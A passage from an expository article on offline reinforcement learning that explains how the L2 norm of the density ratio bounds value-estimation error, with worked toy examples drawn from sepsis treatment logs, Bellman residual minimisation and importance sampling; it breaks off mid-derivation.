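# How L2 concentrability bounds value error in offline reinforcement learning

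## Learning from a fixed log of decisions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each action earns some reward and also changes the situation for the next decision. Its best-known successes come from simulators, in which an algorithm can try an action, observe the result and try something else. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm cannot experiment. It must evaluate or improve a decision rule using only a log of decisions that other people made for their own reasons. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, name adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education among the applications. Accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build, and an algorithm that experimented on real patients or students could harm them with its early mistakes.

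Hospital records are one example. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with intravenous fluids and partly with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they must choose the doses repeatedly during a patient's stay. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a system by Raghu and colleagues that learned dosing from such records. The state consisted of the patient's demographics, laboratory values, vital signs and fluid balance. Each action combined one of five fluid dose levels with one of five vasopressor dose levels, which gave 25 possible actions. The reward came only at the end of the record and was positive if the patient survived.

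A learned rule chooses differently from the doctors whose decisions were recorded. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians withheld vasopressors about 85% of the time and gave no treatment about 25% of the time, and every learned policy chose "no treatment" less often than they did. When the rule would have treated a patient whom the doctors did not, the records don't show how that patient would have responded. At best, they show the outcomes of similar patients who received the treatment. Estimates based on such records can be too high. *ABC'S of AI* discusses OVISS, a model for timing the start of vasopressin, whose estimated effect on mortality was larger than expected from randomised trials of such drugs (their pooled relative risk of death was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04). Error guarantees for these estimates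 depend on how much the sequences of states and actions under the rule differ from those in the log.

### The decision process

A discounted Markov decision process has a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a reward R(s, a) between 0 and R_max, a distribution d₀ of starting states and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. This is a demanding assumption for the sepsis records, because the recorded features must contain everything in the patient's history that bears on what happens next.

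A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

J(π) = E_π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

and lies between 0 and V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter; at γ = 0.99 it is 100. Some authors multiply the return by 1 − γ so that it becomes an average reward per step. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do so, and their error figures are smaller by that factor for no deeper reason.

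The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the process starts in state s with action a and follows π from then on. Write f(s, π) for the average of f(s, a) over the actions that π would choose in s. Then J(π) is the average of Q^π(s, π) over starting states, so anyone who knows Q^π knows the return. To find Q^π one uses the Bellman operator, which turns any candidate function f into a one-step lookahead:

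(T^π f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[f(s′, π)], with s′ from P(· | s, a).

Applying T^π to two functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Q^π is therefore the only function that satisfies f = T^π f. For any other f, the Bellman error, f − T^π f, is non-zero at some state-action pair.

A toy clinic has two states, "ill" and "recovered", with a single action in each and γ = ½. A patient starts out ill, earns reward 0, then moves to "recovered" and stays there, earning 1 at every step. The value of "recovered" is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the value of "ill" is 0 + ½·2 = 1. Suppose we instead estimate the values as f = (2, 4), with "ill" listed first. One step of lookahead gives T^π f = (½·4, 1 + ½·4) = (2, 3), so the Bellman error is 0 at "ill" and 1 at "recovered". The estimate for "ill" is also wrong, but it has no Bellman error because it is consistent with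 the wrong estimate for "recovered". A state's value can therefore be wrong even where the Bellman error is zero, if the inconsistency arises at a later state.

How much such an inconsistency matters to π depends on how often π passes through it. The visitation distribution counts this, with later visits discounted:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a under π).

The factor 1 − γ makes d^π sum to 1. In the toy clinic, d^π puts ½ on each state. The return is the average reward under d^π divided by 1 − γ. Here that is ½ ÷ ½ = 1, which matches the value of "ill".

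### What the log contains

The log consists of tuples (s, a, r, s′), each containing a state, the action that followed, the reward and the next state. The policy that chose those actions is called the behaviour policy. In a hospital, it is the pooled habits of many doctors. Almost all of the theory makes the simplifying assumption that each pair (s, a) comes independently from one fixed data distribution μ, the reward is R(s, a), and s′ follows P(· | s, a). *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) states this assumption in its plain form.

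Real records violate the independence assumption, since successive rows for the same patient are dependent. The usual view is that this adds technical work but changes little else. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point to concentration inequalities for dependent data, which apply when dependence on the past fades quickly enough. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that the model often extends to a single long trajectory. The simplification can matter more because an arbitrary μ need not be a distribution that any policy could produce, and isolated tuples do not show which states followed one another over several steps. In a table of known results, Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, lists a pair of conditions under which complete trajectories from a behaviour policy suffice for learning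 with a reasonable amount of data, while tuples from an arbitrary distribution do not. Zhu and colleagues take a middle course, assuming independent tuples but requiring μ to be the visitation distribution of some behaviour policy.

Such a log can be used for evaluation or learning. In evaluation, the policy π is fixed beforehand, such as a draft dosing guideline, and the goal is to estimate J(π). In learning, the goal is to find a policy whose return is close to that of the best candidate, or of some other policy chosen for comparison. One way to learn is to estimate every candidate's return and keep the candidate with the highest estimate, but this favours candidates whose returns are overestimated, which tend to be those for which the log has little data. The two tasks therefore have different data requirements. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes all-policy coverage,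 where the data must cover every candidate, from single-policy coverage, where they need only cover the comparison policy. An algorithm with no built-in protection against overestimation typically needs all-policy coverage.

### The density ratio and its two norms

To make "cover" precise, divide the visitation distribution by the data distribution:

w^π(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

A ratio of 5 means that π visits the pair five times as often as it appears in the log. By convention, 0/0 counts as 0, and a positive number over 0 counts as infinity. The pairs with μ(s, a) > 0 form the support of the data. If π visits a pair outside the support, the ratio there is infinite. Xie and Jiang rule this out by assuming that μ(s, a) > 0 for every pair.

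The ratio w^π contains d^π, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so it can't be computed directly from the log. Even a hospital that knew its doctors' habits and the new guideline exactly would not know w^π. The exception is a bandit, a problem with only one state, where d^π equals π.

Two norms of w^π are in common use. The sup norm is its largest value over all pairs. The L2 norm, ‖w^π‖_{2,μ} = √E_μ[(w^π)²], is the square root of its second moment, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data.

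Both may be called the "concentrability coefficient", and papers also define the L2 version differently. Zhu and colleagues use the name for the norm, while Xie and Jiang use it for the square of the norm, maximised over the candidate policies. For a single policy, a coefficient of 2 in Zhu and colleagues' paper is therefore a coefficient of 4 in Xie and Jiang's.

The second moment has two other forms. Writing w for w^π and summing over all pairs,

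E_μ[w²] = Σ μ·(d^π/μ)² = Σ d^π·(d^π/μ) = E_{d^π}[w] ≤ max w,

χ²(d^π‖μ) = E_μ[(w − 1)²] = E_μ[w²] − 2E_μ[w] + 1 = E_μ[w²] − 1.

The inequality in the first line holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value. The second line follows from the definition of the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the fact that E_μ[w] = Σ d^π = 1 as long as π stays inside the support. The second moment therefore equals 1 plus the divergence, so it is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when π visits every pair exactly as often as the log contains it. This is why *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* can state coverage as a bound on either the density ratio or the divergence. The constant can differ between papers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) writes the same quantity as 1 plus twice the divergence, because it defines the divergence as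 half the one above.

The second moment equals E_{d^π}[w], the average ratio under the policy's own distribution, so it weights each ratio by how often the policy visits that state-action pair. Suppose, ignoring differences between patients, that vasopressors are given in 15% of logged decisions and a new policy would give them half the time. The ratios are 0.5/0.15 ≈ 3.33 for giving them and 0.5/0.85 ≈ 0.59 for withholding them. The sup norm is 3.33, while the second moment is ½·3.33 + ½·0.59 ≈ 1.96 and the L2 norm is 1.40.

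The gap between the norms can be arbitrarily large. Zhu and colleagues construct a two-action bandit in which the second action has probability ε² in the log and ε under the policy, so its ratio is 1/ε. Because the policy takes this action with probability ε, the action contributes ε·(1/ε) = 1 to the second moment, which totals 2/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the sup norm is 100 and the second moment is 1.98. In infinite state spaces, the ratio can be unbounded while its second moment is finite.

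A bound on the second moment also limits how often π visits pairs that the log covers thinly. By Markov's inequality, the share of visits at which w^π is t or more is at most E_{d^π}[w^π]/t. If the second moment is 2, at most 2% of the policy's visits are to pairs with a ratio of 100 or more.

The L2 version doesn't help with a policy that always chooses an option that is rare in the log. If the new rule gave vasopressors in every case, the ratio would be 1/0.15 ≈ 6.67 at every visit, and the second moment and the sup norm would both equal 6.67. The L2 version helps with policies that rarely depart from the logged decisions, or that depart far from them only on a small part of their path.

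### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Even with good coverage, we cannot estimate the value of each state-action pair separately, because vital signs and laboratory values combine in so many ways that hardly any state occurs twice in the records. Instead, we choose a class F of candidate value functions, such as linear functions of the measurements or neural networks with a given architecture, and pick the member that best fits the data. The theory puts two conditions on F.

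Realizability requires that F contain the target function, which is Q^π when the goal is to evaluate π. In the toy clinic, the true values are (1, 2). The class of all multiples θ·(1, 2) satisfies realizability because θ = 1 gives these values, while the class of constant functions (θ, θ) fails because no θ does, and more data would not change this.

Bellman completeness requires that T^π f belong to F for every f in F. The class of multiples of (1, 2) is not complete, because it contains (2, 4), whose lookahead (2, 3) is not a multiple of (1, 2). For an example of a complete class, suppose the hospital also records each patient's bed number, which does not affect the reward, the course of the illness or the choices of π. The class of all functions that do not depend on the bed number is complete, because if f does not depend on it, neither does T^π f. Chen and Jiang study classes of this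 type, functions that are constant on groups of states. Jiang and Xie list them among the structured cases in which completeness holds, provided that the states in each group behave alike.

The assumption is this strong because the algorithms fit a function to targets of the form r + γf(s′, π), where f is a member of F and usually differs from the true value function. The best prediction of that target from (s, a) is T^π f, so a class without T^π f cannot fit it properly. In ordinary supervised learning, the labels do not change with the candidate function, so realizability is normally sufficient.

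In a finite class, completeness implies realizability. Each lookahead keeps f in the class and reduces its distance to Q^π to at most γ times the previous distance. Since a finite class has only finitely many possible distances, repeated lookahead must eventually reach Q^π. Realizability does not imply completeness, as the multiples of (1, 2) show. Both conditions also have approximate versions, where the analysis includes an extra error term for the shortfall, measured by a μ-weighted squared norm.

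Adding functions to a class never harms realizability, but it can destroy completeness, as Chen and Jiang stress. The class containing only the true values, (1, 2), is complete because lookahead leaves them unchanged. Adding (2, 4) makes the class incomplete, because lookahead turns (2, 4) into (2, 3), which the class lacks. Enlarging a supervised model that fits poorly at least does not reduce its expressive power, but enlarging the class here may worsen the violation of completeness. Jiang and Xie count this among the reasons why choosing a model is so hard in offline reinforcement learning.

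## Evaluating one fixed policy with Bellman errors

Suppose a hospital has drafted a dosing guideline π and wants to estimate its return J(π) from the log before anyone follows it. An analyst fits a candidate value function f and reports the average value that f gives to the starting states,

J_f(π) = E_{s∼d₀}[f(s, π)].

The gap between J_f(π) and J(π) depends on the Bellman errors of f.

### From Bellman errors to an error in the return

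The dependence is an exact identity. For any policy π and any bounded function f,

J_f(π) − J(π) = E_{d^π}[f − T^π f] / (1 − γ).

The proof, which Xie and Jiang write out in a few lines, starts from the fact that J(π) is the average reward under d^π divided by 1 − γ. The rewards therefore cancel from the two sides, and it remains to show that

J_f(π) = E_{d^π}[f(s, a) − γf(s′, π)] / (1 − γ).

Let m_t be the expected value of f(s_t, a_t) when π runs from the start. By the definition of d^π, averaging f(s, a) under d^π and dividing by 1 − γ gives m₀ + γm₁ + γ²m₂ + …. Doing the same with γf(s′, π), which is evaluated one step later, gives γm₁ + γ²m₂ + …. Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves m₀, which is J_f(π). The result is called the telescoping lemma because all the later terms cancel.

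This holds in the toy clinic, where the estimates (2, 4) for "ill" and "recovered" give J_f = 2, while the true return is 1. The Bellman errors are 0 and 1, and d^π puts ½ on each state, so the average Bellman error is ½. Dividing by 1 − γ = ½ gives 1, the difference between the estimated and true returns.

An older inequality, which Jiang and Xie recall, bounds the largest error in f by the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. In the clinic example this bound is 2, which equals the error in the value of "recovered" but is twice the error in the return. A bigger problem is that the bound is small only if the Bellman error is small at every state-action pair, which a finite log cannot ensure when there are more pairs than rows. The telescoping lemma only needs the average Bellman error to be small, and since it averages signed errors, a positive error at one pair can offset a negative one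 at another.

### Moving the average to the log

The lemma averages over the pairs that π would visit, and the log contains pairs drawn from μ. The density ratio converts one average into the other:

E_{d^π}[f − T^π f] = Σ μ · (d^π/μ) · (f − T^π f) = E_μ[w^π · (f − T^π f)].

This step fails if π ever leaves the support of the data, because the sum on the right has no term for pairs with μ = 0. Inside the support it is exact, but w^π is unknown. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |E[XY]| ≤ √(E[X²] · E[Y²]), separates the unknown ratio from the Bellman error. (To prove it, rescale X and Y so that each has second moment 1, then expand E[(X ± Y)²] ≥ 0.) With X = w^π and Y = f − T^π f, the lemma becomes

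|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ ‖w^π‖_{2,μ} · ‖f − T^π f‖_{2,μ} / (1 − γ).

The first factor measures coverage and does not depend on f. The second is the root-mean-square Bellman error over the logged data, which an algorithm can try to make small.

Suppose 80% of the rows in the clinic's log are "ill" and 20% are "recovered". The density ratios are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Their second moment is ½·0.625 + ½·2.5 ≈ 1.56, so their L2 norm is 1.25. The root-mean-square Bellman error is √0.2 ≈ 0.447. The bound is 1.25 · 0.447 / 0.5 ≈ 1.12, slightly above the true error of 1.

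### Estimating a squared Bellman error from single transitions

Bellman residual minimisation picks the f in F with the smallest estimate of E_μ[(f − T^π f)²]. The obvious estimate takes each row of the log, computes the discrepancy f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π), squares it and averages over rows. It is biased, however much data there is. T^π f is an average over all the next states that could follow (s, a), and a row contains only one of them. The expected value of the naive loss is

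E_μ[(f − T^π f)²] + γ² E_μ[Var(f(s′, π) | s, a)].

Ordinary regression has a similar noise term, but it is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one has the lowest loss. Here the noise depends on f, so a function whose values differ little between the possible next states has less of it and can have the lowest loss for that reason alone.

Suppose the ill patient recovers with probability ½ and otherwise becomes "chronic", a state that earns 0 forever. With γ = ½, the true values of "ill", "recovered" and "chronic" are (0.5, 2, 0). Another candidate value function assigns them (0.4, 1.6, 0). Each state makes up a third of the logged data.

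| With unlimited data | True values (0.5, 2, 0) | Rival (0.4, 1.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared Bellman error | 0 | 0.013 |
| Noise from the next state | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| Naive loss | 0.083 | 0.067 |

The rival has the lower naive loss, so the analyst would report a return of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

Baird described the problem in 1995 and proposed double sampling, which draws two independent next states from the same pair. The noise in the two resulting discrepancies is independent, so their product has the right expectation, (f − T^π f)². *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) analyses data in which every record holds two transitions, the second obtained by resetting the system to the same starting point. A simulator can be reset this way, but a hospital cannot return a patient to an earlier condition. A second sample is unnecessary when the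 environment is deterministic, because every draw from the same pair gives the same next state. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) cites a method by Saleh and Jiang that uses this fact.

The problem comes from squaring the estimated residual. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026), for instance, estimates a blend of one-step and two-step residuals without bias from logged trajectories, after weighting each action by the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under the behaviour policy. Squaring that estimate row by row would still add its variance.

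The usual repair for logged data comes from Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, who studied learning from a single trajectory of a fixed policy. It estimates the noise and subtracts it. Let L(g; f) be the average squared error when a function g predicts the target r + γf(s′, π) from (s, a). The best possible predictor is T^π f, and the error that remains is exactly the noise term. Hence

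E_μ[(f − T^π f)²] = L(f; f) − min_g L(g; f).

The algorithm searches a helper class G for the minimising g, so it minimises over f while maximising over g. When the search is restricted to G, the identity holds only if G contains T^π f for every f in F. If G = F, this condition is Bellman completeness.

In the three-state clinic, the rival's lookahead is (0.4, 1.8, 0). If G contains this function and the true values, the corrected losses are correctly 0 for the true values and 0.013 for the rival. If G contains only the two candidates, the best available prediction of the rival's targets is the rival itself, with a loss of 0.067 against 0.070 for the true values, so the rival's corrected loss is also 0. The two candidates then tie, even though the class is realizable and the data are unlimited. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) makes the general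 point that when completeness fails, the procedure cannot properly estimate the mean squared Bellman error, its intended objective.

The helper class can also model the Bellman error itself. For any f,

E_μ[(f − T^π f)²] = max_g E_μ[2g(s, a)·(f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π)) − g(s, a)²],

and the next state now enters without a square, so one draw is enough. Jiang and Xie credit this approach to Dai and colleagues and note that its requirement is nearly the same: G must contain f − T^π f where it previously had to contain T^π f. Both versions alternate between minimising and maximising. For linear functions the corrected loss has a closed-form solution. With neural networks, according to Jiang and Xie, such problems can be difficult to tune.

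### The rate at which the Bellman error falls

Under Bellman completeness, with a finite class F and n independent rows, the function f̂ that minimises the corrected loss satisfies

‖f̂ − T^π f̂‖_{2,μ} ≲ V_max √(log(|F|/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ≲ hides a constant. To see where the rate comes from, fix a function f and write x for its mean squared Bellman error. In a single row with target y, the corrected loss compares (f − y)² with (T^π f − y)². The difference factors into (f − T^π f)(f + T^π f − 2y), and since all of these quantities lie between 0 and V_max, its second moment is at most 4V_max²x. Averaged over n rows, it has mean x and a standard deviation of at most 2V_max√(x/n). Chance can hide the Bellman error only if x is no larger than a few of these standard deviations, which means that x is at most of order V_max²/n. The logarithm appears because the statement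 must hold for all members of F at once. It grows slowly: going from a thousand functions to a million doubles log|F| from 6.9 to 13.8.

Substituting the rate into the central bound gives

|J_f̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ ‖w^π‖_{2,μ} · V_max/(1 − γ) · √(log(|F|/δ)/n).

An error of at most εV_max therefore requires a sample size of order

n ≈ E_μ[(w^π)²] · log(|F|/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²).

The amount of logged data required is proportional to the second moment of the ratio. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the data requirement by 100. Xie and Jiang derive the same dependence for learning a policy, but with the largest second moment among the candidate policies instead of π's.

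These formulas are more useful for comparing policies than for planning a study, because the hidden constants are large. Xie and Jiang's proof bounds the Bellman error with constants of 24 and 172 under two square roots. Suppose the same constants apply to evaluation, with γ = 0.9, a second moment of 2, a million functions in each class and a 5% chance of failure. The log would then need about 1.8 million rows before the bound fell below V_max, and any guess between 0 and V_max already has an error of at most V_max.

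More data also does not reduce the error from a badly chosen function class. In Xie and Jiang's bound, the L2 norm of the ratio and the factor 1/(1 − γ) multiply the error terms for approximate realizability and completeness. If γ = 0.99 and the ratio's second moment is 2, a root-mean-square Bellman error of 1% of V_max gives a bound of 1.41 · 100 · 0.01 = 1.41 times V_max, which guarantees nothing.

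### The route through the largest ratio

Much of the literature reaches a guarantee of the same form by a different chain of inequalities. Writing b for the Bellman error f − T^π f, Jiang and Xie's version runs

|E_{d^π}[b]| ≤ E_{d^π}[|b|] ≤ √E_{d^π}[b²] ≤ √‖w^π‖_∞ · ‖b‖_{2,μ}.

The last step holds because E_{d^π}[b²] = E_μ[w^π b²] and w^π is at most ‖w^π‖_∞. This bound has √‖w^π‖_∞ where the Cauchy–Schwarz bound has ‖w^π‖_{2,μ}. The L2 bound is never worse, because the second moment of w^π under μ is at most the largest ratio. In the clinic example, the largest ratio is 2.5 and the true error is 1. The sup-norm bound is 1.41, and the L2 bound is 1.12.

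Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos had already shown in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (2010) that the performance loss of two iterative algorithms depends on the expected square of a density ratio, whereas earlier results used its supremum. The supremum is still common. Chen and colleagues, for example, define concentrability by the maximum density ratio. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) converts Bellman error into a loss of value through the square root of a concentrability coefficient times the error, but notes that a weaker assumption would suffice.

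In the two-action bandit of Zhu and colleagues, the largest ratio is 100 and the second moment is 1.98 when ε = 0.01. The second action could be a rarely used drug that appears in 0.01% of the log's rows and that the new policy would give to 1% of patients. The L2 norm is 1.41, while the square root of the largest ratio is 10, so the two bounds differ by a factor of 7.1 and the sample sizes they imply differ by a factor of about 50.

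In this example, the L2 bound is closer to the actual error than the sup-norm bound. There is only one decision, so γ = 0 and the Bellman error is the error in the estimated reward. If f is right about the standard drug and wrong by e about the rare one, the return is off by 0.01e, because the policy gives the rare drug to 1% of patients. The root-mean-square error over the log is √0.0001 · e = 0.01e, so the L2 bound is 0.014e and the sup-norm bound is 0.1e. If f is instead wrong by e about the standard drug and right about the rare one, the return is off by 0.99e, and the bounds are about 1.41e and 10e.

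With continuous measurements the gap can be infinite. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) gives the example of a standard normal target distribution and data from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance 0.9. The data distribution has slightly thinner tails, so the ratio of target density to data density grows without limit far from the centre. The ratio's second moment under the data distribution is still finite and very close to 1. For a data variance v above ½ it equals v/√(2v − 1), which is 1.006 at v = 0.9 and 1.34 at v = 0.6. When v is ½ or less, the second moment is infinite too.

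### Squared errors under the policy

The sup-norm argument also bounds E_{d^π}[b²], the mean squared Bellman error over the states and actions that π visits, while the Cauchy–Schwarz argument bounds only the average E_{d^π}[b]. The average is enough for estimating J(π). Using f to compare individual patients requires more, because positive and negative errors that cancel in the return do not cancel for a single patient. Jiang and Xie note that guaranteeing a small average of (f − Q^π)² over some distribution of patients requires coverage that controls squared errors over the visits π would make starting from that distribution.

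A finite second moment still says something about the squared error. Choose a threshold t. Pairs with a ratio of at most t contribute at most t · E_μ[b²] to E_{d^π}[b²]. Pairs with a larger ratio receive at most a share E_μ[(w^π)²]/t of the policy's visits, by Markov's inequality, and b² is at most V_max² there. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same kind of split, with a clipped ratio for the well-covered part. Balancing the two contributions yields, up to a factor of 2, what Cauchy–Schwarz gives directly:

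E_{d^π}[b²] = E_μ[w^π b²] ≤ ‖w^π‖_{2,μ} · √E_μ[b⁴] ≤ V_max · ‖w^π‖_{2,μ} · ‖b‖_{2,μ}.

The right side contains ‖b‖_{2,μ} to the first power, while the sup-norm bound contains its square, so the squared error falls like 1/√n instead of 1/n. Halving the root-mean-square error along the policy's path therefore takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times when the ratio is bounded. Higher moments give rates between these two. If the p-th moment of the ratio is finite, Hölder's inequality gives a rate of n^(−(1 − 1/p)), so a finite fourth moment gives n^(−3/4).

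A better analysis cannot remove the slower rate in general. The two-action bandit shows this when ε = 1/√n, where n is the number of rows in the log. Each row contains the rare drug with probability 1/n, so the whole log misses it with probability of about 37%. The log is then the same whether the drug's reward is 0 or V_max, so any estimate is wrong by at least V_max/2 in one of the two cases. Because the policy gives the drug with probability 1/√n, the estimate's mean squared error under the policy is at least V_max²/(4√n) in that case, even though the second moment stays below 2. The same mistake can cause an error in the return as small as V_max/(2√n), which is consistent with the central bound.

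Additional assumptions can restore the fast rate. Ma and colleagues study ordinary regression, without sequences of decisions, when the training and target distributions differ. For a D-dimensional function class and a density ratio with second moment M, they obtain a squared error under the target distribution of order MD/n, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the basis functions, scaled to unit size under the target distribution, are uniformly bounded. The bandit violates this assumption as ε shrinks, because a function that is nonzero only on the rare drug must equal 1/√ε there to have unit size. Their estimator also weights each row by its density ratio, capped at √(nM), but in offline reinforcement learning the analyst does not know that ratio.

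When the ratio is at most B, Ma and colleagues need no weights, because any function's mean square under the data distribution is at least 1/B of its mean square under the target. They found no such relation with M in place of B. They use unweighted ridge regression, which penalises large functions without a hard limit on their size. Choosing the best-fitting function from a class of fixed size can do much worse than ridge regression. They construct problems with B near n^(2/3) in which the fixed-class estimator's error stays above a constant however large n becomes, while the ridge estimator's error falls like n^(−2/9). Bellman residual minimisation in its basic form also searches a fixed class, so a bounded ratio does not by itself make it the best method for this purpose.

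### When Cauchy–Schwarz is exact, and when it is loose

If the Bellman error is proportional to the density ratio, f − T^π f = c·w^π, then

E_μ[w^π · c·w^π] = c·E_μ[(w^π)²] = ‖w^π‖_{2,μ} · ‖c·w^π‖_{2,μ} for c > 0,

and the central bound holds with equality. In the clinic the ratios are (0.625, 2.5), and c = 0.4 gives Bellman errors of (0.25, 1). The function with these errors is f = (2.25, 4). It overstates the return by 2.25 − 1 = 1.25, and the bound is 1.25 · 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.25. Such a function always exists when the ratio is bounded, because one can solve f = T^π f + c·w^π for f just as one solves the Bellman equation for Q^π, treating c·w^π as an extra reward. If nothing is known about f beyond its mean squared Bellman error over the log, no smaller coefficient than ‖w^π‖_{2,μ} will do.

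A fitted function rarely has errors in this pattern, which would require an error of one sign throughout that grows in exact proportion to the ratio. Suppose that there are only K state-action pairs, so that the analyst can estimate each one separately. A pair with probability μ(s, a) has about nμ(s, a) rows, and its Bellman error is roughly independent noise with variance σ²/(nμ(s, a)), taking σ to be the same everywhere. The average Bellman error under d^π then has variance

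Σ (d^π)² · σ²/(nμ) = σ² E_μ[(w^π)²]/n.

The second moment is part of the exact variance here. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound for the same estimate is larger than the typical error by a factor of √K, or ten times larger with 100 pairs, because ‖f − T^π f‖²_{2,μ} adds up the noise of all K pairs without the cancellation between them. This excess comes from the complexity of the function class, not from the measure of coverage. For linear functions, *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) derives a sharper bound without the factor log|F|.

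There is also slack when π stays close to the data. If d^π = μ, the L2 norm of the ratio is 1, and the bound still allows an error as large as the whole root-mean-square Bellman error. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), which applies residual minimisation to reasoning in language models, uses a version of the inequality for functions that average to zero over the data. In that case χ²(d^π‖μ), the second moment minus 1, can replace the second moment. For a general Bellman error b, subtracting and adding its average over the log gives

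|E_{d^π}[b]| ≤ |E_μ[b]| + √χ²(d^π‖μ) · ‖b‖_{2,μ}.

In the two-action bandit, the coefficient of the last term is 0.99 instead of 1.41. For a policy whose second moment is 1.01, the coefficient falls from about 1.005 to 0.1. The new term E_μ[b] averages the Bellman error without squaring it, so one sampled next state per transition is enough to estimate it. Adding a constant k to f everywhere raises its Bellman error by (1 − γ)k, so the analyst can choose k to make the average over the log zero, which removes E_μ[b] up to sampling error.

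## Evaluating a policy by reweighting the log

An analyst can also estimate J(π) without fitting a value function, by averaging the logged rewards with more weight on those that π would earn more often than the doctors did. The variance of a weighted average grows with the second moment of its weights, so the L2 norm of a ratio matters here too.

### Weighting whole trajectories

Suppose the log contains n complete trajectories τ of H steps each, and the analyst knows the probabilities π_b(a | s) with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. Importance sampling multiplies the return of each trajectory, G(τ) = Σ_t γ^t r_t, by a product of action ratios and averages the results:

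W(τ) = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t),

Ĵ = (1/n) Σ_i W(τ_i) G(τ_i).

This estimate is unbiased. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. Only the action probabilities differ between the two policies, so the rest cancels and W(τ) equals Pr_π(τ)/Pr_b(τ). Hence

E_b[W·G] = Σ_τ Pr_b(τ) · (Pr_π(τ)/Pr_b(τ)) · G(τ) = J(π),

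provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that π might take. The argument needs no function class, and it holds even if the Markov property fails.

The difficulty is the variance, which can be as large as V_max² E_b[W²]/n. If the action ratios ρ at different steps are independent and identically distributed under the behaviour policy, the second moment of their product is the product of their second moments. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, write this as

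E_b[W²] = (E_b[ρ²])^H = (1 + χ²)^H,

where χ² is the one-step chi-squared divergence. The policy that raises the use of vasopressors from 15% to 50% has a second moment of 1.96 per decision. Over 20 decisions, this compounds to about 700,000. A policy that raises their use only to 20% has a second moment of 1.02 per decision and 1.47 over all 20. Jiang and Xie draw the general conclusion. If no action ratio exceeds C, the error is of order V_max √(C^H/n), which stays moderate only if C exceeds 1 by an amount of order 1/H. Importance sampling over trajectories therefore suits short problems and policies very close to the doctors' own.

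Reweighting can fail even with one state and two actions, A and B. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, and the policy under evaluation always chooses A. With 20 steps, a trajectory's weight is 2^20 if all 20 logged actions are A, which happens with probability 2^−20, and 0 otherwise. The weight has mean 1 and second moment 2^20, about 1.05 million. A log of 1,000 trajectories has about a 0.1% chance of containing an all-A trajectory. Otherwise, the estimate is 0, whatever the reward for A.

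Two standard refinements help only to a limited extent. Step-wise importance sampling weights each reward only by the action ratios up to its own step, so the weight on the first reward has a second moment of 2, but the weight on the last still has one of 2^20. Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which keeps the estimate within the range of the logged returns. This can greatly reduce error when the weights are uneven but not all 0. In a simulated robot-arm task with weights spanning one or two steps, *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* reports a drop in mean squared error from 204 to 0.24. But in the 20-step example, the weights in most logs are all 0, so the self-normalised estimate is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

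### Weighting single decisions

The same 1,000 trajectories contain 20,000 decisions, and about half of them are action A, which is plenty of data for evaluating a policy that always chooses A. The visitation ratio w^π is 2 for A and 0 for B, so its second moment is ½·2² = 2. Weighting each logged reward by this ratio and averaging estimates the policy's reward per step with a standard error of 0.7%.

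The Markov property explains the difference. There are 2^20 possible action sequences, but they all pass through the same state, and what follows A there does not depend on the earlier actions. Importance sampling over trajectories ignores this and treats each sequence as a separate case. Let W_t be the product of the action ratios up to step t, and let w_t be the ratio of the two policies' visit probabilities at that step. Then

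w_t(s, a) = E_b[W_t | s_t = s, a_t = a],

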